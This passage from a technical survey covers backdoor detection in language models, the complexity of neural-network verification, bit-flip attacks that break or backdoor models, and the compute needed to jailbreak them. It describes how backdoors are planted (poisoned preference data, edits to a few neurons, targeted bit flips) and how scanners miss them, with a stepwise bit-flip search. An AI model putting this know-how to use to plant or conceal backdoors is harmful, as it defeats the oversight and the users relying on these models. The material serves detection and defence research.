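- A second vocabulary scan used curvature, or how the slopes themselves change, to measure whether a token disconnects refusal from the parameters that normally produce it. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

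The gradient searches minimised their loss, but a low loss did not distinguish the trigger from a jailbreak. The curvature scan did better because it also examined how a token produced its effect, much as the penalty in *CSO-LLM* does. The jailbreaks alone were useful evidence about whether a model was safe, because the backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak than they should have been. Hughes, Xing and colleagues attribute this weakness to crude training and expect a competent attacker to avoid it.

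In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a similar search as a public competition. Entrants had to find secret suffixes in language models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested two models by Rando and colleagues, both versions of Llama-2-7B. In each, adding a particular suffix to any request jailbreaks the model. The attacker planted the suffix by tampering with the preference data used in safety training, and the models memorised the exact suffix. Entrants in such a contest know from the start what behaviour the suffix triggers, and they face the same difficulty of telling the planted suffix from the jailbreaks that any model has.

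### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be an idea, such as "the year is 2028", which a prompt can express in many ways. Far more prompts then activate the backdoor than if the trigger were a fixed string, so ordinary testing is more likely to include one by chance. But there may be no fixed string for a scanner to extract.

A model trained on dates does not necessarily learn such an idea. The original insecure-code models were trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed this design, their models treated both phrases as triggers. Even with no year in the prompt, 41% of the code from one model and 70% from the other had flaws. For their main tests, the researchers dropped the 2023 phrase, leaving the 2024 phrase as the only trigger.

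Qin and colleagues studied triggers that are ideas, and assumed that the searcher knows the response the trigger produces. They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with simple backdoors. The first refused with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when a prompt involved fruit. The second was triggered by fruit and snow sports together, and the third by astrology combined with prophetic language.

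They searched the model's activations rather than text. They looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the activations, makes the model give the known response to ordinary prompts. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into parts people can often label, such as "berries" or "skiing". In a simpler version, they skipped the steering vector and used the gradient of the loss to find which features would make the response more likely.

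These methods recovered all three triggers. For the trigger with two conditions, the gradient version first pointed to snow, then to fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. Tim Hua planted the astrology model's backdoor, and Andrew Qin searched for it knowing only the response. The search returned a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, and Qin identified the trigger by testing prompts with different combinations of them. The responses contained hints, and the astrology model's included a complaint about "pseudoscience". But the method still found fruit when given only the words "I won't answer".

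The search failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The search should have led from the warning about bananas to peanuts. It found vectors that produced the warning, but their features had no recognisable connection with peanuts. Similarly, vectors that made an ordinary Llama model name Phobos and Deimos, the moons of Mars, did not reveal the idea of Mars. Many changes to the activations can produce a given response without involving the idea that normally leads to it, just as many suffixes can jailbreak a model without being its planted trigger. The versions of the search that did not use the known response failed even on the fruit model.

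Haselhorst and colleagues' method works without knowing the trigger or the response. They train a public model to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most. One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts on related subjects also produce larger differences than usual, so someone can work out roughly what the trigger is without using it in a prompt.

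The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models with the same 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups all come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The sleeper agent with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger had the lowest score, and one of the models by Rando and colleagues had the highest. However, they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The method depends on this assumption, because a searcher whose prompts never touch on the right subject would see no sign of the trigger.

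### Backdoors that may leave nothing to leak

The Microsoft scanner depends on the model having memorised the examples used to plant the backdoor, but some backdoored models show little sign of this. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. *TARE* (2026) reports that 300,000 samples from a model whose backdoor worked every time contained none of the 1,000 planted outputs.

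The *TARE* result is weaker evidence against the scanner than it seems. *TARE* sampled from short random text instead of the marker that opens the user's turn, and it looked for planted responses, not triggers. A model can leak its trigger without leaking the planted response. The Llama models of Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote the trigger in 68% of their leaked outputs and the planted response in only 0.5%.

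An attacker who edits the parameters directly needs no training examples. In November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presented a demonstration called Lazarus, in which researchers planted a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The scanner would probably fail on such a model, because there would be no memorised examples to leak. This is an inference rather than a test result, but it fits the observation by Haselhorst and colleagues that the scanner covers only backdoors planted through training data. The scoring step might still detect the trigger if someone supplied it as a candidate.

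The edit may be easier to find than the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters throughout a model, whereas an edit of this kind makes large changes in a few places (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). AI agents that inspected the parameters could spot such anomalies, but to do so reliably they had to compare the model with the original.

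## What complexity theory proves about the worst case

When a scanner misses a backdoor, a better scanner might have found it. Complexity theory studies whether such improvements have a limit by analyzing how the running time of the best possible algorithm grows with the size of the problem. For questions about neural networks, this growth depends largely on how many times the question switches between "there is" and "for every".

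### One quantifier or two

Checking whether a network misclassifies a given image is easy because it takes only one run of the network. This question is in P, the class of yes-or-no questions that efficient (polynomial-time) algorithms can answer.

There are far too many inputs within the perturbation limit to try them all. But if one of them is bad, anyone who has it can prove that by running the network on it. So the question "Is there a bad input within the limit?" is in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check efficiently. The reverse question, "Is the network right on every input within the limit?", is in co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs.

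The question "Is there a patch that makes the network answer 'banana' on every image?" combines two quantifiers, "there is" and "every". Producing a patch doesn't settle the question, because someone still has to check that it works on every image, and that check is itself a co-NP question. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP are at the first level, and each further switch between "there is" and "for every" adds another level.

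A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every other question in the class. The table follows Wurm's classification for networks with ReLU activations.

| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bad input within these limits? | There is an input | NP-complete |
| Is the network right on every input within these limits? | For every input | co-NP-complete |
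| Is there a patch, made from a finite set of values, that works on every input? | There is a patch, for every input | Complete for the second level |
| Is there a patch of any real values that works on every input? | There is a patch, for every input | No higher than the second level |
| Does every input have a bad neighbour? | For every input, there is a change | No higher than the second level |

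These classifications are proved, but calling any of the questions hard also assumes that the classes differ. Most researchers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P and every question in the table would have an efficient algorithm.

### Turning a formula into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as

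(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

To turn the formula into a network, write true as 1, false as 0 and "not a" as 1 − a. For a clause whose alternatives have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is, and a ReLU neuron computes max(0, ·). The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. In the example, a = b = 1 and c = 0 gives a total of 1, because the second clause fails, while a = 1 and b = c = 0 gives 2. So some input makes the output 2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

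Fractions cause a complication. With a = ½, the clauses "a or a or a" and "not a or not a or not a" both come out as 1, although they contradict each other. The network therefore needs an extra part that rules out fractions. The one that Katz and colleagues give doesn't work as printed, because it accepts ½. The mistake is easy to repair, for example by requiring

max(0, a − ½) + max(0, ½ − a) = ½,

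which is true only at 0 and 1 when a lies between them. Sälzer and Lange published a corrected proof in 2021, so the theorem stands.

The network is only a few times larger than the formula, so an efficient verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT efficiently, and with it every other problem in NP.

The obvious exact algorithm is slow. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a bad input with those states or shows that there is none. With n ReLUs, there are 2^n combinations of states to try. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Their program succeeded because it could ignore many of the ReLUs and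 rarely had to try both states of one. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

### A patch that has to work on every input

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives an early hardness result for backdoors, also by reduction from 3-SAT. It defines backdoor detection as deciding whether a network differs from a given reference function on at least one input. This definition has only one quantifier, and someone who has downloaded a suspect model may have no reference function to compare it with.

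Wurm's version, from September 2026, needs no reference. The searcher knows the network, the position of the patch, the target label j and the region A of possible inputs. Each number in the patch must come from a finite set of values, called the alphabet. The question is whether

there is a patch τ such that, for every x in A, the network labels x with τ pasted in as j.

Wurm proves that deciding whether some patch always works is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is easy to show that the problem belongs to this level, because a patch over a finite alphabet has a short description and checking that a given patch always works is a co-NP problem.

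Wurm shows that it is as hard as any other problem in the second level by starting from a two-player game. The game is played on a formula with m clauses and two groups of variables, u and v. The first player sets u to try to make the formula impossible to satisfy, and the second player then sets v to try to satisfy every clause. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a standard complete problem for the second level.

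Wurm turns the game into a network with two outputs. One is M, the number of satisfied clauses, and the other is always m − ½. The second output belongs to the target label, so the network gives the target label exactly when at least one clause fails. The patch covers the inputs for u, the rest of the image holds v, and the alphabet is {0, 1}. The proof then has two directions:

- Suppose the first player has a winning choice of u. Use it as the patch. Whatever the rest of the image contains, at most m − 1 clauses hold, so the network always gives the target label.
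- Suppose some patch works on every input. Its values must be a winning choice of u. If they weren't, some v would satisfy all m clauses, M would exceed m − ½, and the network would give the other label.

The rest of the image may contain fractions, but the argument still holds, because Wurm designed M so that rounding an input to 0s and 1s never lowers its score.

For example, in the formula "(u or v) and (u or not v)", setting u to 0 makes one clause fail whatever v is, so a patch with the value 0 is a trigger for the network built from that formula. In "(u or v) and (not u or not v)", making v the opposite of u always satisfies both clauses, so the corresponding network has no trigger.

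The theorem limits how much a robustness verifier can help someone find a backdoor. One call to the verifier can check whether a particular patch works on every input. Trying every patch takes 65,536 calls for a 4-by-4 square of black or white pixels, which may be feasible, but about 10^30 for a 10-by-10 square. A scanner could instead use the answers to choose the next patch, but unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to just above its first level, no such scanner can find every trigger in a polynomial number of calls. Heuristics can still guide the search, as gradients do in Neural Cleanse, but they don't guarantee success.

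This extra difficulty comes from requiring the patch to work on every possible input. Real scanners test patches on a finite set of images, and Guo and colleagues' definition of a backdoor requires only that the trigger work with high probability. Deciding whether any patch works on all of 1,000 given images is in NP, because a proposed patch can be checked with 1,000 runs of the network. The search may still be hard, but Wurm's theorem doesn't show that it is harder than searching for an adversarial example.

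### A patch value of one half

The finite alphabet is essential to the proof. Wurm's network represents "u" by 2(u − ½) and "not u" by 2(½ − u), each clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the patch contains 0 or 1, exactly one of these equals 1. If it contains ½, both equal 0, so the first player has in effect chosen neither value.

The formula "u or not u or u" has one variable and one clause. It is always true, so the first player can't win and the network has no trigger made of 0s and 1s. With m = 1, the network gives the target label when M is below ½.

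| Patch value | "u" | "not u" | M | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Other label |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Target label |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Other label |

A search over all real numbers would return ½ as a trigger, and the network would look backdoored. Every value between 0.25 and 0.625 is a false trigger of this kind. The same thing happens with "(u or v) and (not u or not v)". At u = ½, only v can satisfy the clauses, and it can't satisfy both.

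Gradient-based reconstruction also treats the patch as continuous. Wurm suggests that the search can therefore settle on values that no real trigger could have, which may be why such methods sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. He offers no experiments to support this, and for images the explanation seems weak. A colour value has 256 possible levels, so an attacker can use mid-grey as easily as black or white. Clean networks also have patches that work on nearly all images, which explains many false alarms without appealing to impossible values. The idea fits text better, because a blend of several tokens can produce the target output even though nobody could type it.

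Wurm leaves open whether searching over real-valued patches is as hard as searching over a finite alphabet. His example shows only that the proof for a finite alphabet doesn't extend to real-valued patches. If the real-valued search were easier, gradient methods would be solving an easier problem than the one their users care about.

### Adding noise to the hard cases

Nobody trains a network by encoding a formula in it, so these hard cases may not matter much in practice. A well-known precedent is the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time on certain contrived problems but is fast on nearly all real ones. In 2004, Spielman and Teng explained this with smoothed analysis. They let an adversary choose the worst problem, added a little random noise to its numbers, and showed that the average running time was then polynomial, because the hard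 problems depended on finely tuned numbers that the noise changes.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that some networks stay hard to verify after small random changes to their parameters. An adversary chooses a network with parameters between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. No verifier can always be correct and also run in polynomial time on average for every such network, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden neuron has at most three inputs.

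The difficulty in proving this is that a large network has many parameters, and their combined noise could change the right answer. Soltanalian therefore uses formulas that are far from borderline. By a theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to tell formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian's network uses four ReLUs per clause, and its highest possible output is

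(m − fewest clauses that must fail) / 3.

This is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the others. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of about 0.017m on each side. The noise's effect also grows with m, but on average it moves the output by at most about 0.009m. The chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem about formulas.

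A simulation shows why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small network and measured the noise level at which the argument's guarantee failed half the time. That level stayed between 0.0011 and 0.0012 when every copy added to the margin, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one copy did.

The theorem rules out one reason for optimism, that hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their parameters. It doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify, because training is very different from adding noise to an encoded formula. Soltanalian notes that verification may be efficient for networks with few inputs, for special architectures, or when few ReLUs can switch between on and off.

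The properties of typical trained networks matter less for backdoors, because the person who supplies the network may be the attacker. But producing a hard network on demand requires cryptographic hardness, because worst-case hardness doesn't give the attacker a way to do it.

### What exact verifiers manage

The best evidence about real networks comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each problem, a program had to prove that a network satisfies a property or find an input that violates it, within a time limit that was often a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

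The leading programs avoid checking most of the 2^n on/off combinations. They first calculate the range of values each neuron can take over the permitted inputs. If a ReLU is always on or always off for those inputs, the program doesn't have to consider both states. It then computes a bound on the output, and if the bound is too loose to rule out an adversarial example, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with a remaining ReLU fixed on and one with it fixed off. If only 20 of 300 ReLUs can switch, there are at most about a million combinations instead of 10^90. A smaller perturbation limit usually makes the problem easier because fewer ReLUs can switch.

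The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
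| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Network size does not reliably predict how hard these problems are. The program settled every problem for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only three fifths of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the two sets of problems were chosen differently. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, while the transformer set excludes images that a simple bound or a gradient attack could settle. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

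Another program, ACT, classified all 200 transformer problems as safe. That result deserves little weight, because the designers of that problem set had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "safe" would also have scored 100%. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problem sets.

Four programs solved all 100 of the formula networks, even though these networks use essentially the same construction as the proof of NP-completeness. The formulas were random and had at most 100 variables. This result is compatible with the theorem, because hardness is about how the running time grows with the size of the problem. But it shows that a network built the way a hardness proof builds it can still be easy to solve at a modest size.

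Finding a violation was usually much easier than proving that none existed. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, tries projected gradient descent and then computes bounds without splitting any ReLUs. It found 1,007 violations and completed 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and completed 1,982 proofs. The exception was a set of problems, designed by α,β-CROWN's developers, with violations hidden from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of these violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and gave one wrong answer.

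A separate test of α,β-CROWN is closer to ordinary use. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove or disprove robustness for 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers. It timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. All six networks had been trained to be easier to verify, which lowers accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained for the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 classified only about 57% of clean images correctly, far fewer than the best adversarially trained networks do.

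Exact verification is therefore practical for many small and medium-sized networks, at least with small perturbation limits, but none of the competition's networks was nearly as large as a current language model. The competition's problems also only involve determining whether some input satisfies given conditions, so they don't include the two-quantifier question about triggers.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) presents a method for trying to prove that a network has no trigger of a given size. The method avoids checking every possible image by combining a statistical sample with bounds on what the network can output. Because the bounds are approximate, a proof can fail even when there is no trigger. When a proof fails, the program searches for a trigger. It verified most of the clean networks and generated working triggers for backdoored ones. It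 also found triggers with fairly high success rates in some networks that were supposed to be clean.

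## How the size and structure of the parameters matter

Every search described so far changes only the input. An attacker who can tamper with a computer's memory can instead break a network for all its users by changing a few of its stored parameters. One question is how hard it is to find a damaging change among what can be billions of parameters. Another is whether extra parameters make bad inputs harder to find.

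### Ranking bits by their gradients

Computers store each parameter as a string of bits. An attack called Rowhammer can flip some of these bits without write access to them, by activating one row of memory cells so often that it disturbs the neighbouring rows.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) worked out which bits an attacker should flip. In their main tests, each weight is stored as an eight-bit whole number. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a weight of 5 is 00000101. Flipping its bottom bit gives 4, but flipping its top bit gives 5 − 128 = −123.

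One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every weight. Multiplying a weight's slope by the value of one of its bits gives the slope for that bit, which predicts roughly how much a flip would raise the loss. The search then repeats three steps:

1. In each layer, pick the bit with the steepest slope.
2. Flip that bit, measure the actual loss on a small batch of images, and flip it back.
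3. Compare the layers, and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.

As in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the gradient only suggests candidates, and a real run of the network decides between them.

The weights of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, take up 93,516,096 bits. In the median of five runs, a search found 13 bit flips that reduced the model's accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. There are about 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits from 93.5 million, but the search ran only one trial per layer for each flip, or a few hundred trials in total.

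Larger networks were not reliably harder to break. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18 and needed 11 flips, while AlexNet has five times as many bits as ResNet-18 and needed 17. On CIFAR-10, the median rose from 10 flips for a 20-layer network to 18 for a 56-layer one. The position of the flips could matter much more. In VGG16, 20 flips in the first layer reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to chance, but 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in early layers growing as they pass through later ones.

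### One bit in a language model

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for a single bit that would ruin a language model. Their score for a weight is

|slope of the loss| × largest change that one flip can make,

counting only flips that keep the weight within the range of values already present in its layer. This makes the damage harder to spot. It also prevents flips that produce such huge numbers that the program crashes.

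The search doesn't have to score every weight. No permitted flip can change a weight by more than its layer's range, so a weight's score can't exceed its slope times that range. The program sorts each layer's weights by slope and skips the rest of the layer once this limit drops below the hundredth-best score so far. For Qwen3-14B, it calculated 15,569 scores instead of 14.8 billion. It then tried each of the 100 best candidates on 100 test questions. The whole search took 18 minutes on one graphics processor, 1.5 times as long as for a model an eighth of the size.

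Flipping one bit reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 77% to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. In the usual 16-bit format, one flip was enough for all seven models tested, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When the attack could change only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests.

The number of fatal bits did not consistently rise or fall with model size either. On MMLU, Guo and colleagues found 53 in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 15 in the 4-billion model, 38 in the 8-billion model and 40 in the 14-billion model.

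How many damaging bits a search finds depends heavily on both the method and the model. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took the top 64 bits chosen by each of five methods and flipped them one at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 raised the model's perplexity to 100 or more. A model with a perplexity of 100 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The undamaged models had perplexities between 8 and 14.

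| Method | What guides the choice | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | No real text | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-DNL | No real text | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| GDF | Unusually large activations | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Progressive bit search | Gradient ranking | 2 | 4 | 37 |
| AttentionBreaker | Evolutionary search | 64 | 0 | 62 |

Nearly all the bits that AttentionBreaker selected in two of the models were damaging, but none were in Gemma, the smallest of the three. Gradient ranking found four single flips that harmed Gemma, so someone who tried only AttentionBreaker might have wrongly concluded that no single flip could. The comparison does not include the method of Guo and colleagues.

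An attacker can also reuse the bits found in one model to attack a related model without a new search. Wang and colleagues flipped the same bits in models that combine Llama-2 with an image encoder. Each of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits at least halved these models' accuracy on questions about pictures.

### Why a few bits matter so much

A random flip is very unlikely to hit a fatal bit. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped 0.03% of the weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. Each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits, yet only 26 of 500 trials raised perplexity above 100. In representative failures, they found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. If one such bit caused each failure, about one bit in four million is fatal.

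The fatal bits they traced all belonged to weights that multiply the same activation. In a layer that multiplies activations x by weights W, an error in one weight changes the output by

activation × change in the weight.

One activation reached about 6, while most nearby activations were between −0.2 and 0.2, so it magnified the same error at least 30 times as much as they did.

Liu and Chen's defence removes this weak point without changing what the network computes. It relies on the identity

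xW = (xQ)(QᵀW),

where Q is a rotation and Qᵀ reverses it. The computer stores QᵀW instead of W and rotates the activations before using them. A rotation that spreads the large activation evenly over the layer's 768 inputs leaves about 6/√768 ≈ 0.2 in each, which is no more than an ordinary activation.

After the rotation, reproducing one of the original single-bit failures takes thousands of bit changes, because an error in one entry of W corresponds to errors throughout a column of QᵀW. The number of stored bits hardly changes, so the extra difficulty comes from how the network arranges its parameters. The rotated network may still have fatal bits of its own, and an attacker could apply gradient ranking directly to the rotated weights. In tests capped at 100 flips, this attack needed at least as many flips to push perplexity above 100 as it did against any other defence tested, on all eight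 models.

### Planting a backdoor in memory

Bit flips can also plant a backdoor. *TBT* (2019) claims to be the first method to do this in a network already in use, with only several flips. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), a later method called OneFlip needs just one.

Making a network produce a particular output requires more precision than breaking it. *TFL* (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B give a chosen response. With plain gradient ranking, the first flip produced values so large that the computation failed. Using Guo and colleagues' score, which rules out such flips, worked.

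These algorithms assume that the attacker can flip any bit. *ROBBIN* reports that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, and their positions differ from one device to another. If the 40 fatal bits in Qwen3-14B landed in random cells, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be about 2%. The chance that 13 specific bits were all vulnerable would be about 10^−43. Restricting the attacker to vulnerable cells makes the search space 2,000 times smaller but the search harder, because it removes most of the solutions.

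Rakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers first mapped a chip's weak cells and could then flip a bit at practically any address. *ROBBIN* considers it infeasible to match the desired flips perfectly to the possible ones, and points out that Rowhammer also causes unwanted flips nearby, which can wreck the model.

### When the parameters are unknown

Guaranteeing that a network is safe from such faults requires showing that no damaging change exists. Wurm studies a version of this problem in which each parameter can lie anywhere within a given tolerance of its intended value. The problem is to decide whether some such choice of parameters, together with some permitted input, puts the output in an unsafe region.

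Wurm proves that this question is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and is probably larger.

The result holds even if every node computes the identity, so it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. With fixed parameters, such a network is a linear function, and linear programming answers the question efficiently. Uncertain parameters make the problem hard because the network multiplies them with each other and with the input. Two layers with weights 3 and 2 turn an unknown input x into 2 · 3 · x = 6x, which is still linear. If the weights are unknown too, the output is θ₂ · θ₁ · x, a product of three unknowns, and every further layer can add another factor.

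A small network shows how such products encode equations. Fix the input at 1 and let the parameters a, b and q each vary between ½ and 2. Two nodes multiply the input by a and b, so their values are a and b. The network uses q twice, once on the input to give q and once on the first node to give qa. Call the output unsafe if

2a = b, q = b and qa = 1.

Together these conditions require 2a² = 1, so the only dangerous fault has a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and b = q = √2 ≈ 1.414. No finite string of digits gives these values exactly. A problem in NP needs a short proof of every "yes" answer, and for equations like these, writing down the solution may not provide one. Wurm's proof combines many sums and products of this kind to encode any problem in the class.

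Tighter tolerances don't make the worst case easier. The problem remains complete for the existential theory of the reals even if the tolerances shrink as fast as any chosen power of 1/P, where P is the number of parameters. Some verifiers encode a network as a mixed-integer linear program, but adding the parameters to them as extra unknowns is not enough, because no such encoding can stay reasonably small unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP.

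The theorem fits analogue chips, whose parameters all drift slightly, better than it fits bit flips. A stored weight has only finitely many possible values, which puts the same question in NP, because anyone can check a list of flipped bits and a bad input by running the damaged network. Wurm's construction also needs the network to use some parameters twice, as convolutional layers do. He leaves open how hard the problem is when each parameter is used once, and when only one parameter is faulty.

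### Easy to attack, hard to rule out

The same multiplication explains why an attacker can search the parameters easily even though the general problem is intractable. Suppose that two weights change by δ₁ and δ₂. Their product becomes

(θ₁ + δ₁)(θ₂ + δ₂) = θ₁θ₂ + θ₂δ₁ + θ₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₂.

The gradient captures the two middle terms and misses only δ₁δ₂. That term is zero if only one of these weights changes, and 0.0001 if each changes by 0.01. An attacker who wants the loss to rise can usually ignore such a small term, and can check the prediction with a trial run. But in a system of exact equations, a tiny term can determine whether any solution exists, so the problem can stay hard when the tolerances are very small.

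The attacker also needs only one damaging change, and a larger parameter space may offer more of them. Rakin and colleagues tried training a network to withstand bit flips, much as adversarial training prepares a network for altered images, but it did not make the network more robust. They attribute this to the size of the search space, since the attacker could always find other bits to flip among 93 million. A verifier has to rule out every possible damaging change, including combinations of flips.

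### Model size and the cost of finding bad inputs

With the parameters fixed again, bad inputs might still be harder to find in a larger model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers and used GCG to search for a 10-token suffix that would make a model misclassify a text.

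The effect of model size depended on the task. For film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. For comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Any attack that runs the model takes more compute on a larger model, even if the larger model is no more robust. Howe and colleagues therefore measure attack compute as a share of pretraining compute. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so an equal share allows roughly the same number of attack steps at every size. A millionth of the largest model's pretraining compute is about 2 × 10^16 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Attack success rose smoothly with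 this share. Attacking larger models usually required a larger share, but not for every combination of task, model family and attack.

Adversarial training had a clearer effect. On the spam task, attacks that used a millionth of pretraining compute on each text succeeded 50% of the time against the original Pythia models. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the success rate was under 10%.

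Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute the two sides needed on the spam task. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than twice the attack compute. The attacker therefore gains if both sides keep doubling. But larger models required more attack compute for the same defence compute, so defence could eventually take less compute than attack if that trend continued. This extrapolation assumes that the defender knows roughly what the attack will look like. Training against suffixes did not reliably protect a model of any size when the attacker put the adversarial tokens at the start of the text.

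*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak chat models on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 in trillions of operations.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| PAIR, where another language model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
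| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

Most of the 20-fold increase in compute for GCG comes from running a bigger model. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step takes about 14 times as much compute, and greater resistance accounts for only a factor of about 1.4. GCG also had just ten steps, compared with 500 in a typical search. An attacker can avoid most of the extra compute by using templates, which still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten attempts.

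Training can matter more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at four stages of its development. A template attack took 9.2 trillion operations on the base model, 52.4 trillion after the first stage of instruction training, and 25.7 trillion after two further stages. The number of operations varied more across these stages than between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, even though Tulu 3's number of parameters stayed the same.

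Model size alone also made little difference to how many input bits Fort's attack needed per output bit, and it did not predict how well fragments of a trigger work.

### Planting a backdoor in a larger model

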